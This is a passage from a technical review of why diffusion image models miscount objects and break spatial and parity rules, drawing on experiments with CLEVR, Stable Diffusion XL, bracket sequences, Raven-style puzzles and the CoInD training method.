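Dependencies also weaken as noise increases. In the two-cell picture with exactly one object at an unspecified position, the correlation between the cells' noisy values is −0.5 at σ = 0.5 but only −0.06 at σ = 2. Bradley suggests that local conditional scores could determine the number and positions of objects early, while the noise is high, and leave the finer interactions for later steps.

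None of this implies that a network will learn such a score. Training images with one to three objects are compatible with many rules for what to draw at six locations, so only experiments can show which rule a network learns.

### More objects than in training

Bradley trained diffusion models on CLEVR scenes of 128 by 128 pixels, with 500,000 images for each number of objects. The main models trained on images with one, two or three objects. They had the same network design and the same images, and differed only in how they received the locations:

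- A grid of 16 by 16 cells recorded how many objects had their centre in each cell.
- The same grid recorded only one object, chosen at random, and left the others unlabelled.
- A list gave the coordinates of every object, in randomly chosen slots out of ten.

Bradley then supplied up to twelve locations and used an automatic classifier to count the objects in 1,024 pictures per setting. A model "sometimes succeeds" at a number K if it draws K objects in at least half of the pictures and at least K − 2 objects in 90% of them. Its score was the highest K for which it met this standard at K and every smaller number.

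To test whether locality causes the difference, Bradley also built local versions of the two models that failed. These denoise each grid cell using only the 40 by 40 pixel patch around it, the patch's position, and the location labels inside the patch. The training images and the type of label stayed the same. The table shows the highest number of objects each model reached.

| Location input | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
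|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with all locations | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid with one location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all locations | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid with one location, local version | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all locations, local version | not tested | 9 | not tested |

In the middle column, only the model with the full grid went beyond the three objects in its training images. The local versions of the other two models both reached nine. When Bradley enlarged the one-location model's patches until each covered the whole image, the model failed again, so the improvement came from the restricted view and not from another feature of the patch design.

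The score is generous because it evidently counts pictures with too many objects as successes. With seven locations, the full-grid model drew exactly seven objects in 79% of pictures and six in most of the rest. With nine locations, the local version of the one-location model drew eight objects in 28% of pictures, nine in 34% and ten in 31%. The local version of the list model drew nine or more objects in only 43% of its pictures, below the 50% threshold, and it often put objects in the wrong place.

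The nine-object pictures match what a factorised distribution should produce. The average count was 8.9, close to the number of locations, but the total varied from picture to picture because no part of the model tracks it. Patches can also interfere with one another. Some test locations are only about 18 pixels apart, so one patch may contain several labels even though training patches never contained more than one. Some training patches also showed objects with no label, which may have taught the model to add objects where none belonged.

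### Measuring what each prediction depends on

Like Niedoba and colleagues, Bradley measured dependence on pixels by calculating how much the prediction at one pixel changes with each input pixel. The size of the smallest square patch that contains 90% of the sum of the squared values shows how local the prediction is.

For the conditions, Bradley removed one location label at a time and measured how much the prediction changed at each labelled place. Write I(k, m) for the effect of label k on the prediction at location m. The measure of conditional locality is

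Σ I(k, k) / Σ I(k, m)

where the lower sum covers every pair of label and location. A value of 1 means that each label affects only its own location. If four labels all affected all four locations equally, the value would be ¼.

The main comparison used four locations, one more than any training image had. At high noise, the full-grid model's prediction at each location depended almost entirely on that location's label. In the one-location and list models, predictions at some locations depended on none of the labels, and predictions at others depended on several labels for distant locations. At low noise, when the noisy picture already shows where the objects are, all the models' predictions depended on nearby pixels and little on the labels.

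Dependence on distant pixels was a less reliable sign of failure than the response to the labels, which matched the result in both successful and failing models. The one-location model failed even though it used pixels about as locally as the full-grid model. The list model depended on distant pixels even at high noise.

Bradley repeated the measurement on seven models at three points in their training. Models with higher conditional locality generally exceeded their training counts by more, and in several models both locality and this margin rose during training. The local versions show that imposing locality is enough to produce the improvement, which the correlation alone could not establish.

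These results are also relevant to the dispute over whether locality comes from the network or the data. The three main models used the same architecture and images, so only the format of the location input determined whether each region learned to respond to its own label. Bradley does not take a side, but thinks both the network and the data probably contribute.

### Failure from too little factorisation

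Under the factorisation hypothesis, errors come from missing dependencies. In the failing CLEVR models, the problem was an extra dependency, because the prediction for one region changed with labels that belonged to other regions. A new combination of labels therefore gave every region an unfamiliar input. In the full-grid model, each region still received a familiar input, with one label nearby and no others.

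The contrast is sharper between the models trained on single objects. The ordinary version always drew exactly one object, even when the input contained no locations. It had learned from the training images that there is always exactly one object, a rule that a product of independent regions cannot express. This rule also made it fail when given five locations. The local version could not learn the rule and drew five objects, although some of them merged.

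Which model is better depends on what the input specifies. The ordinary model's rule suits the prompt "exactly one object", which leaves the position open. A list of five positions already determines the count, so any further dependency between the regions hinders generation. The three-legged trousers are like the first case, since nothing in the input specifies where each leg should go.

A model may draw too few objects because it has learned the training counts too well. To distinguish this from a factorised distribution, one can remove or change the condition for one object and check whether distant objects change too.

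### Stable Diffusion XL

Bradley ran a version of this test on Stable Diffusion XL, with a prompt for a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right. To measure a word's influence, Bradley replaced its token with an empty one and recorded how the denoiser's prediction changed at different places in the latent, then averaged the results over ten starting noises.

The model depended mainly on nearby parts of the latent, especially at low noise, but its response to the words was almost the same everywhere. Removing "dog" affected the left and right sides of the picture about equally. The model also rarely put all three animals in the correct places, which fits the CLEVR results. But it wasn't compared with a version that responded locally to the words, so the missing locality may not have caused the failure.

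Some methods for existing generators impose something similar by restricting each phrase to a given area of the picture. Bradley interprets their success with several objects as further support for the theory. But the user has to supply the areas, so these methods skip the step of turning "on the left" into a location.

Most conditions in a text prompt don't have a separate region of the image. "In the style of Van Gogh" changes every pixel, including those of the cat. The theory can still apply if the model converts the picture into internal features, with separate features for style and content. The lemma then holds for features instead of pixels. This is harder to achieve, because the network must learn the conversion, its inverse and how both change with the noise level.

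A small CLEVR experiment suggests that this can happen to some extent. Bradley trained a model on pictures of one to five objects and gave it the objects' colours instead of their locations. When it was given seven colours, 16 of 64 pictures had seven correct objects and 42 had six. That met a looser standard, which required all the objects in only a quarter of the pictures.

Bradley derived a test for Stable Diffusion XL from the theory. If two concepts use separate features, the average changes they cause at the highest noise level must be at right angles (a cosine similarity of zero). Bradley recorded the network's internal activity for 24 short prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories, and subtracted its activity for an empty prompt. Similarities were 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts in the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts in different categories.

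The difference is in the right direction, but 0.27 is well above zero. In the internal features, similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as between them, compared with 1.42 times in the output pixels and 1.31 times in the latent. The internal features separated the categories only slightly better than the pixels did, and in some layers no better. A similarity of zero is necessary but not sufficient for the features to be independent. Bradley describes the experiments on this model as suggestive.

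The training images of Stable Diffusion XL are unknown, so nobody can be sure which combinations are new to it. Bradley therefore also examined a model trained on about 50 million captioned Flickr images and searched the captions. The search found a cat eating sushi but no cow jumping over a candlestick, yet the model drew some plausible versions of the cow scene. Its internal features separated categories about as well as those of Stable Diffusion XL. The cow images show that the model can combine concepts in new ways, but not that local conditional scores are the reason.

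### When the input gives a number but no locations

The success in CLEVR depends on explicit object locations, which few users of image generators provide. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that this input makes Bradley's models hard to compare with ordinary text-to-image generation. They trained models that received only the number of objects. Counting became much more accurate when the objects in the training images stayed within fixed cells of a radial grid, so some information about possible positions helps even when it comes from the training images rather than the input.

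Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested counts outside the training range. Their models trained on pictures of two to seven circles, again with only the number as input, and then had to draw zero, one, eight or nine. A small transformer was right 52.5% of the time, although one of its three training runs failed on every new count except zero. A mostly convolutional network of the same size was right 79.6% of the time. Its stronger bias towards nearby pixels might have helped, but the network was worse than the transformer at drawing circles of new sizes and arrows at new angles.

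Bradley's lemma is little help with a condition such as "nine circles". The region for that condition is the whole picture, so the formula does not restrict how the pixels depend on one another. Local conditional scores can fill nine positions once something else has chosen them, but choosing exactly nine requires distant parts of the picture to depend on one another.

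## Whether models learn rules that link separate parts of a picture

The most direct test of the factorisation hypothesis is to train a generator on pictures in which one part determines another, then check how many of the pictures it generates obey the rule. In such tests, diffusion models learned some rules exactly, learned others only roughly, and missed some completely. They generally did better with rules visible in pairs of parts than with rules that involve many parts. Most of these models received no prompt, so a weak text encoder cannot explain their errors.

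### Rules the models missed

Lu and colleagues trained a model on pictures of brackets in a row. Each row had an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. The model was a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network with some attention layers. Its training images covered half of the valid rows of eight brackets, or 5% of the valid rows of 16. It soon drew clear brackets, but with 16 brackets, about half of its rows broke the rule until the end of training, the same rate as if each bracket were chosen independently. With eight, it eventually copied many training images but still broke the rule in 25% of its pictures.

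This is a parity rule, meaning it depends on whether a number is even or odd. Changing any single bracket breaks the rule, so checking a row requires looking at every bracket.

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) used a parity rule to vary the difficulty. They trained transformers on pictures of 6 by 6 cells, each black or white. The 36 cells form groups of equal size, and every group must contain an even number of black cells. The table shows the results with 4,096 training pictures.

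| Cells per group | Result | Training steps until 90% of pictures obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | about 1,000 |
| 3 | learned | about 10,000 |
| 4 | learned | about 100,000 |
| 6 | learned in some runs | about 100,000 when it succeeded |
| 9 or more | not learned | not reached in 1,000,000 |

Larger models learned the easier rules sooner, but even the largest, with about 130 million parameters, failed with groups of nine. Missing examples cannot be the reason, because a group of nine cells has 256 valid patterns and each appears about 64 times in the training set.

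More data helped only indirectly, by delaying the point at which models begin to copy whole training pictures. That point depends on the size of the training set and hardly at all on the rule. For N pictures, the medium-sized model started copying after about 35 × N^1.14 steps, which is roughly 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. With 1,024 or 2,048 pictures, it began to copy before it had learned the six-cell rule. Even with 65,536 pictures, only one of three runs learned the rule.

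Wang, Finn and Liu also trained autoregressive transformers of matching design. These learned the small groups faster than the diffusion models did, but they also learned only groups of up to six, so the failure with large groups is not specific to diffusion.

Lu and colleagues also tested a second rule, in which each picture contains four handwritten digits and the top two must have the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 satisfy the rule. The researchers trained on 470 of these and kept 200 for testing. Eventually, about 90% of a transformer's pictures satisfied the rule, compared with 20.6% of a U-Net's. But both models had mostly memorised the training combinations, and fewer than 0.5% of their pictures showed a valid combination absent from training.

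The U-Net's errors do not quite match a factorised distribution either. If it had drawn each digit independently from its marginal distribution, about 7% of its pictures would have had matching sums, and about 2% would have shown one of the 200 withheld combinations. In fact, more of its pictures had matching sums and fewer showed withheld combinations. By the end of training, it had evidently learned some of the links between digits by partly memorising particular combinations, not by learning a rule.

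### Rules the models learned

The same kind of U-Net learned to nest brackets properly, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, although this rule sounds harder than parity. After about 60,000 training steps, the model's accuracy rose and it began to produce valid sequences outside its training set. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlations between brackets, such as the first always being an opening bracket and the last a closing one.

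Wang, Finn and Liu likewise found that a rule can span the whole picture and still be easy to learn. The model learned a rule fixing the number of white cells among all 36 with about as little training as the easiest parity rule. In grids of six symbols where each row had to contain every symbol once, the model was almost always right within about 1,000 training steps. Latin squares add the same requirement for columns, and Sudoku also adds it for blocks. The model produced many new valid grids of both kinds, but its accuracy stayed further from 100%, and it learned the columns much later than the rows. Each requirement is simple, so the difficulty seems to lie in meeting several at once.

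*Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024) tests more abstract rules with puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle has three rows of three panels, and the same rule applies to every row, such as the number of objects growing by one from panel to panel. The puzzles were grids of whole numbers that stood for shapes, sizes and colours, so the models did not have to draw anything. The researchers defined 40 rules, withheld five from training and supplied 4,000 examples of each of the other 35.

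The best diffusion model applied a single rule to all three rows in 70.9% of its puzzles, compared with 34.6% for the best autoregressive model. If each row had independently followed one of the 35 training rules, all three would have agreed only about 0.1% of the time, or somewhat more because a row can fit several rules. The diffusion models had therefore learned a dependency between distant parts of the picture. They had not done so by copying, since no row in 800,000 puzzles from one of these models exactly matched a training row.

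The autoregressive models did especially badly on rules about number and position, the properties that image generators get wrong. Diffusion models had the most trouble with "exclusive or" rules. Under such a rule, if the first panel contains circles and triangles and the second contains triangles and squares, the third must contain circles and squares. This is another parity rule, since every shape appears in an even number of the three panels. The diffusion models also needed thousands of examples per rule, and learning collapsed with 400. They never applied any of the five withheld rules to all three rows.

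### Rules the models learned only roughly

Shadows and perspective involve continuous quantities, so a picture can come close to obeying the rules that govern them. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces four such tasks, each with a rough rule and an exact one. In the first task, the rough rule is that the sun and a pole's shadow must be on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow must lie on a straight line. The sun is always twice as high as the pole in the training images, so the exact rule makes the shadow as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole.

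A U-Net learned each task from 2,000 or 4,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels and then generated 2,000 images. An automatic check discarded 25% to 42% of these because it could not find all the parts. The table gives the results for the rest. R² measures how closely the parts follow a straight-line relationship, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns show attempts to improve the output, discussed below.

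| Task | Exact rule | Pictures breaking the rough rule | R² | R² with guidance | R² with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | all three in line | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | sizes fit distances | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Two touching circles | radii in a ratio of √2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Two squares | sides in a ratio of 1.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

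This model put the sun and the shadow on the same side once in about 1,400 pictures. A generator that drew them independently would do so about half the time, and its R² would be near zero. The model had clearly learned that the two depend on each other, but it had not learned the precise relationship.

Only ten of the sun pictures came within 1% of the exact ratio. This threshold is very strict, because 1% of a pole 6 to 13 pixels tall is about a tenth of a pixel. The R² values are better evidence of imprecision, since the same measurement gave values near 1 for the training images.

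On the sun task, Han and colleagues raised R² from 0.19 to 0.85 by doubling training from 200 to 400 passes through the data, but continuing to 4,000 passes added almost nothing. They saw no noticeable improvement from using five or ten times as many images, 64-by-64-pixel images, or transformers with up to 130 million parameters (the U-Net had 14 million). For this rule at least, too little data and low resolution are poor explanations for the models' errors.

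### Why training can leave a rule out

Lu and colleagues attribute the parity failures to local generation bias, which they also blame for garbled lettering. Their proof concerns a small two-layer network. Suppose its prediction for one symbol depends only on that symbol's noisy value. Training would strengthen a connection to a second symbol if the second symbol's value helped to correct the prediction on average. Under a parity rule for three or more symbols, any two of them are independent, so the average benefit is zero and the connection does not grow. They also prove that training from very small initial weights brings the network close to predicting each symbol from its own noisy value alone.

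The network can still learn to use all the entries eventually. When Lu and colleagues trained such a network on lists of 8 and 16 entries, its error fell in three stages. The network first learned a straight-line function of each entry's own value, then the best function of that value alone, and finally the correct function of all the entries.

The proof doesn't cover every rule in the paper. Lu and colleagues say that any two symbols are independent in their datasets, but this is false for the addition task. If the first digit is 0, the second is ten times as likely to be 9 as 0. It is also false when a picture must contain a fixed number of objects, as in the ten-cell row.

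A simple calculation shows why large parity groups give training so little to work with. Write +1 for a white cell and −1 for a black one. Given the noisy values of the other cells in its group, the best estimate of a cell's value is

∏ tanh(xⱼ / σ²), over every other cell j in the group

If σ = 1 and each of the other cells has a noisy value of 1, each factor is 0.76. In a group of three, the other two cells then give an estimate of 0.58, which is a useful hint that the cell is white. In a group of nine, the other eight give only 0.11. At much lower noise the hint is strong but unnecessary, because the cell's own noisy value already reveals its colour, and at much higher noise the hint disappears. This fits Wang, Finn and Liu's finding that rule learning takes place around σ = 1.

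A weak training signal could also explain the approximate shadows. A shadow that is one pixel too long changes far fewer pixels than a shadow on the wrong side, so correcting it barely lowers the average error. Han and colleagues also blame the training objective, and they prove that a certain network always retains some error on an exact rule. But each part of that network receives only its own patch of the picture, so the network could not represent a link between patches under any objective. The proof is therefore weak evidence about real U-Nets and transformers, which can represent such links.

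Lu and colleagues test whether a trained denoiser works locally by using the same kind of pixel sensitivities as Bradley. Their local dependency ratio is the share of a region's total squared sensitivity that comes from its own pixels. A value of 1 means the rest of the picture has no influence on the region. On the addition task, the U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio started high and fell between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, just as its accuracy rose.

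The same measure gave high values for two large text-to-image models asked for "a blackboard with formulas". FLUX.1 had a ratio of 0.93 early in sampling and about 0.80 later, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 started at 0.97 and fell to 0.45. These numbers are hard to interpret because there is no comparable figure for a model that writes sensible formulas. The ratio also has a high baseline in models that predict noise or velocity. Predicted noise equals (x − D(x)) / σ, where x is the noisy image and D(x) is the predicted clean image. The x term counts as local dependence even if D(x) draws on the whole picture.

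### Smooth scores and extra shapes

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. A mode is a cluster of likely images, separated from other clusters by images that never occur. The exact score changes abruptly between two modes because the sampler must go to one or the other. A neural network learns a smoother version of the score, so some samples fall between the modes.

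Their simplest example uses single numbers instead of images, with three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 of these numbers sometimes produced values between neighbouring clusters. These values became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap between clusters. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the learned score with the exact one, so the error came from the network and not the sampler.

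They then trained a model on pictures with three columns, one reserved for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each shape was present half the time and never appeared twice in the same picture. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape more than once, such as one square near the top and another near the bottom.

These duplicates are less clearly a case of interpolation. Interpolating halfway between a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom gives two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Similarly, replacing σ² with a larger number in the exact formula for the earlier two-cell picture makes the score smoother, but the probabilities for the two cells still add up to one object. A second complete object appears if each cell stops responding to the other, as in a factorised distribution.

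Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation of the picture. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map in which pictures with two squares lie between the two normal kinds. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. A partly local denoiser would explain the duplicates at least as well, although a duplicate rate of 5% means it must have learned most of the dependency.

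### Hands, shadows and mirrors

Hands with too many fingers are the most familiar example of a broken rule. The common explanation that hands in ordinary photographs are small, partly hidden or holding something can't fully account for these errors. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still drew hands with missing or extra fingers, sometimes six to eight in total. Of the generated hands they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had the wrong number.

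If each finger developed without enough information about the others, we would expect hands with the wrong number of well-formed fingers, as with the three-legged trousers in the work on local scores. A badly deformed finger is a different kind of error because it is wrong regardless of the other fingers. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) separates the two errors by using a classifier to remove severely deformed hands before counting the fingers.

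The evidence on shadows and reflections in prompted pictures is anecdotal. Han and colleagues tried prompts such as a palace under a bright sun and a toy lion in front of a mirror on several models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and DALL·E 3. Some pictures had shadows pointing the wrong way or several shadows for one building. The lion's reflection faced the camera, as the lion did, though the mirror should have shown its back. They generated five pictures per prompt and picked out the unreasonable ones, so the examples show that these errors occur but not how often.

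If the model had drawn the reflection independently, as a fully factorised distribution implies, the mirror could have contained a different toy or nothing at all. It contained the same lion, so the model had linked the two regions but applied the wrong geometry. In the sun task, too, the model learned that a link exists but not its exact form. Infinity, an autoregressive image model, made similar mistakes, which again suggests that they are not specific to diffusion.

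### Attempts to correct the errors

Han and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pictures that obey the exact rule from pictures that obey only the rough one. They used it either to guide the sampler towards pictures that obey the exact rule or to filter out finished pictures that don't. Both methods helped a little, as the table above shows. Although the classifier was trained specifically to detect these small deviations, it was right only 60% to 80% of the time on test images. Training it also requires knowing the rule in advance.

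Aithal and colleagues' filter detects bad pictures without using a rule about their contents. They noticed that when a picture will turn out wrong, the predicted clean image keeps changing unusually late in sampling. Rejecting the samples with the most variation removed 95% of the pictures with duplicate shapes and kept 95% of the good ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the bad pictures and kept 81% of the good ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation* (2025) instead adjusts the network's attention and tests this on the same shapes and hands.

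Better sampling can also reveal rules that a model has already learned. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky gave one diffusion model the first eight panels of each puzzle and had it generate the ninth. With a common method for filling in missing parts, it completed the rule in 26.1% of cases. With a more accurate method, which keeps several candidates and reweights them, the same model succeeded in 45.2%. The best autoregressive model reached 62.4%, though it was worse at generating whole puzzles.

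*Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models* (2025) has the generator finish some parts of a picture before others. Its main test is a Sudoku grid made of images of handwritten digits. Standard diffusion models failed this test. Generating the cells in sequence greatly reduced the errors, and the network itself could predict a good order. In principle, a model with an exact score would solve the puzzle without a set order, so the improvement suggests that a network can predict one cell from finished neighbours more accurately than it can coordinate many half-finished ones. *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* (2026) builds on the same models and uses more computation during sampling.

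Changes to training are still mostly proposals. Wang, Finn and Liu suggest adding memory units accessible from every part of the picture, training the network to detect parity as an extra task, and starting with small groups before moving to larger ones.

### How well these rules represent prompted scenes

Parity is a poor model of most spatial relations. "A cat to the left of a dog" involves two positions, and you can infer a lot about one from the other. A parity rule over 16 elements is broken by changing any one of them, and no everyday scene works that way. The parity results prove that a diffusion model can end up with a factorised distribution, but they don't make it likely that this is why a generator confuses left and right.

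The rough rule, that the sun and the shadow belong on opposite sides, is much closer to "left of", and a small model trained on 4,000 images broke it only once. Much larger models often got positions wrong in GenEval 2, but they can probably represent the relation, since a small model learned a similar one so easily.

In the sun pictures, however, the relation is always the same, and the model can learn it from pixels alone. Photographs show cats on both sides of dogs, so the model has to learn which words describe which arrangement. Photographs also vary more, because the sun is often outside the frame, the ground is uneven, and the camera angle changes. A large training set may therefore contain fewer clear examples of a given rule than its size suggests, which matters if learning a rule takes thousands of them.

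The exact rules correspond better to reflections, perspective and matching fingers, where a picture can have the right parts in roughly the right places and still look wrong. In both the synthetic and the prompted results for these cases, the models usually capture that parts of the picture depend on each other but often get the exact relation wrong.

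## What training data teaches about combinations

A rival to the factorisation hypothesis is that generators reproduce whatever correlations their training data contain and fail on combinations the data lack. Experiments support much of this for colours, objects and positions. Models link attributes that happened to appear together in training, and they get worse as more combinations are missing. This hypothesis explains counting errors less well, because models can miscount even when every number is equally common in their data.

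### Counts and relations in web captions

Jeong and colleagues measured how often counts and spatial relations appear in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images that many generators trained on. They sampled 5% of the captions that contained a number word and used a language model to keep only the numbers that counted physical things, as in "two dogs" but not "USB 3.0". The frequency of a count correlated with how accurately Stable Diffusion 3 drew it. Among spatial phrases, "in front of" appeared more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of".

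*Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) made a similar comparison for verbs. A search of about 1.3 billion LAION captions found a subject, verb and object in roughly 10% of them, and about 769 of these triples were used as prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. People rated how well each picture matched its prompt. According to the paper, frequency in the training data predicted the model's performance.

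Neither correlation proves that rarity causes the errors. Captions mention small numbers more often, but small numbers might be easier to draw even if all numbers were equally common. Researchers can only separate these explanations by controlling the training set. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) controlled it for spatial relations, and measured how completely and evenly the captions and pictures covered them. Models generalised better when the coverage was more complete and even.

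### Links that should not exist

A handwritten 4 can be any colour, so a model of coloured digits should treat digit and colour as independent. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, tested whether diffusion models do. They used ten digits and ten colours and built three training sets:

- an even set, with all 100 combinations equally common
- an uneven set, with all 100 combinations, but two favoured colours making up about half the pictures of each digit
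- a partial set, with only two colours for each digit (one for the digit 9), which leaves out 81 combinations

Every digit and every colour appeared in all three sets.

To see what a model has learned, Gaudi and colleagues used it as a classifier. They added noise to a picture and asked the denoiser to predict the noise, supplying a different label each time. The label that gives the smallest error is the one the model considers most probable:

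P(label | picture) ∝ P(label) × exp(−average squared error with that label)

Supplying digit and colour together gives a joint distribution P over the 100 pairs. Supplying them separately gives one distribution over digits and another over colours, whose product is Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if P equals Q, which means the model treats digit and colour as independent given the picture. It normally cannot exceed one bit, but the published values go up to 2.75, so they are useful only for comparing models.

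The table compares an ordinary model with CoInD, the researchers' altered version. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures with the right digit and colour, first when the ordinary model received both labels at once, then when the sampler added separate scores for digit and colour. For the partial set, the percentages cover only combinations absent from training.

| Training set | JSD, ordinary | JSD, CoInD | Both labels, ordinary | Added scores, ordinary | Added scores, CoInD |
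|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.16 | 0.10 | 99.98 | 98.15 | 99.99 |
| Uneven | 0.30 | 0.15 | 99.98 | 86.10 | 99.95 |
| Partial | 2.75 | 1.17 | 33.14 | 7.40 | 52.38 |

The ordinary model's divergence rises as the training set moves away from independence. Gaudi and colleagues derive this from the training objective. If the model receives only the digit, the best it can learn is

P_train(x | digit) = Σ P(x | digit, colour) × P_train(colour | digit)

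where the sum runs over all colours. With the partial set, the condition "4" therefore means a 4 in one of two colours, and the condition "green" means one of the two digits that were green in training. If these don't overlap, adding their scores pulls the picture towards incompatible targets.

This explanation doesn't cover the even set, where the formula gives the correct distribution for each digit. Gaudi and colleagues take the remaining divergence of 0.16 as evidence that full coverage is not enough. The effect is small, less than two percentage points of accuracy, and some of the divergence could come from measuring at only five noise levels. But CoInD closed the accuracy gap with the same sampler, so ordinary training seems to leave a slight error.

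The digit model's error, like that of Bradley's failing CLEVR models, is an extra dependency, the opposite of what the factorisation hypothesis predicts. The model links colour to shape because the two were linked in its training pictures, and in one test it exaggerated the link. When given only the condition "4" after training on the uneven set, it produced colours with an entropy of 1.71 bits, compared with about 3.0 bits in the training set and 3.32 bits for a uniform choice among ten colours.

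### Training for independence

CoInD adds a penalty to the usual training error. For two attributes A and B,

penalty = ‖score(A, B) − score(A) − score(B) + score(no condition)‖²

total = ordinary error + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero when the score for both attributes together equals the result of the usual rule for adding scores. For pictures with more than two attributes, training uses a random pair each time to limit computation. The weight λ has to be chosen carefully, because the penalty is also zero for a model whose output doesn't depend on its conditions. In the experiments, accuracy first rose with λ, then fell as the labels began to lose their effect on the model's output.

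A small example shows how the penalty helps with a missing combination. Suppose each of two attributes is −1 or +1, every combination is a bell curve around the corresponding point, and training omits only (+1, +1). Independence then requires

score(+, +) = score(+, −) + score(−, +) − score(−, −)

The right-hand side is the score of a bell curve centred on (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), the missing combination. Subtracting the empty background in the two-cell picture worked for the same reason. In an ordinary model's training data, the first attribute is +1 only around (1, −1) and the second is +1 only around (−1, 1). Adding the model's separate scores produces samples between those two points.

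With the partial digit set, CoInD raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 7.4% to 52.4% when adding scores, and from 33.1% to 68.8% when supplying both labels at once. The average covers some unseen combinations that succeeded more than 90% of the time and others that almost never did. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms with six attributes, accuracy with added scores rose from 51.6% to 91.1%. However, the ordinary model already drew 95.9% of the unseen rooms correctly when it received all the labels at once.

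The results for real faces were mixed. Gaudi and colleagues trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and left out all smiling men. Given the labels for both "smiling" and "male", the ordinary model drew a smiling man in 2.5% of its pictures and CoInD in 8.6%. When the scores for the two labels were added together instead, CoInD did so in 8.8%, compared with 10.6% for the ordinary model and 24.2% for a method that trains a separate model for each attribute. However, CoInD's faces looked much more like real photographs of smiling men. The researchers suggest that a smile is hard to control because it takes up so little of the picture.

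They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same photographs. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct pictures from 14.2% to 49.2% when the sampler combined two prompts, "photo of a smiling celebrity" and "photo of a male celebrity". With one prompt for both attributes, the share rose only from 56.6% to 58.6%. Users normally write a single prompt, so they would benefit little unless the model has serious gaps in its training data.

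In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, also from 2025, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti left blonde women out of the training data instead. The altered objective reduced the divergence from 1.68 to 0.36, about the same as for an ordinary model trained on every combination (0.37). Accuracy on the requested attributes rose from 41.3% to 85.4%. They then generated 20,000 faces covering all combinations and trained a classifier on them to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy on its worst group was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for a classifier trained on the ordinary model's pictures and 73.3% for the best rival method trained on real photographs. Overall accuracy fell to 84.1%, from 90.0% with the ordinary model's pictures.

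CoInD requires a fixed list of labelled attributes and assumes they are independent in the real world. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) allows one attribute to influence another and aims to remove only the misleading part of the link between them, but it assumes that the recorded attributes account for all of the bias. Neither approach addresses a prompt for exactly five objects in ten cells, because the count is a single attribute and the missing dependency is between the cells.

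### Counting with every number in the training set

Jeong and colleagues tested rarity and missing combinations separately with MOSAIC, a set of computer-rendered scenes that they presented at ICML 2026. The camera looks down from above and no object hides another. There are three basic tasks:

- colour: a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours
- spatial relation: a sphere at one of ten angles around a brown sphere
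- count: one to ten identical spheres

The models receive these properties as simple labels, so a text encoder cannot distort them. Jeong and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer, each with about 90 million parameters, on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures. Some training sets were even, with every value of a property equally common, and others were skewed to imitate the frequencies of counts in LAION. In the skewed set of 100,000 pictures, the most common value appeared in 22,550 and the rarest in 3,000. For each condition, a classifier checked 50 pictures generated by the model from the point in training with the best validation accuracy.

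Accuracy for colours and spatial relations stayed above 90% with every training set, including the skewed ones. Counting was almost perfect with 2,000 training pictures, fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000, when the U-Net reached 96.2% on the even set. Skew had little effect on this pattern. The model did well with 2,000 pictures by copying, since nearly all its outputs closely matched particular training pictures. With 10,000, it could no longer memorise the whole set but had not yet learned to count.

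Higher numbers were harder to draw even when they were equally common in the training data. When trained on 10,000 pictures, with about 1,000 for each number of spheres, the U-Net drew the correct number 100% of the time for one sphere and 44% for ten. The correlation between frequency and accuracy in LAION may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of drawing many objects.

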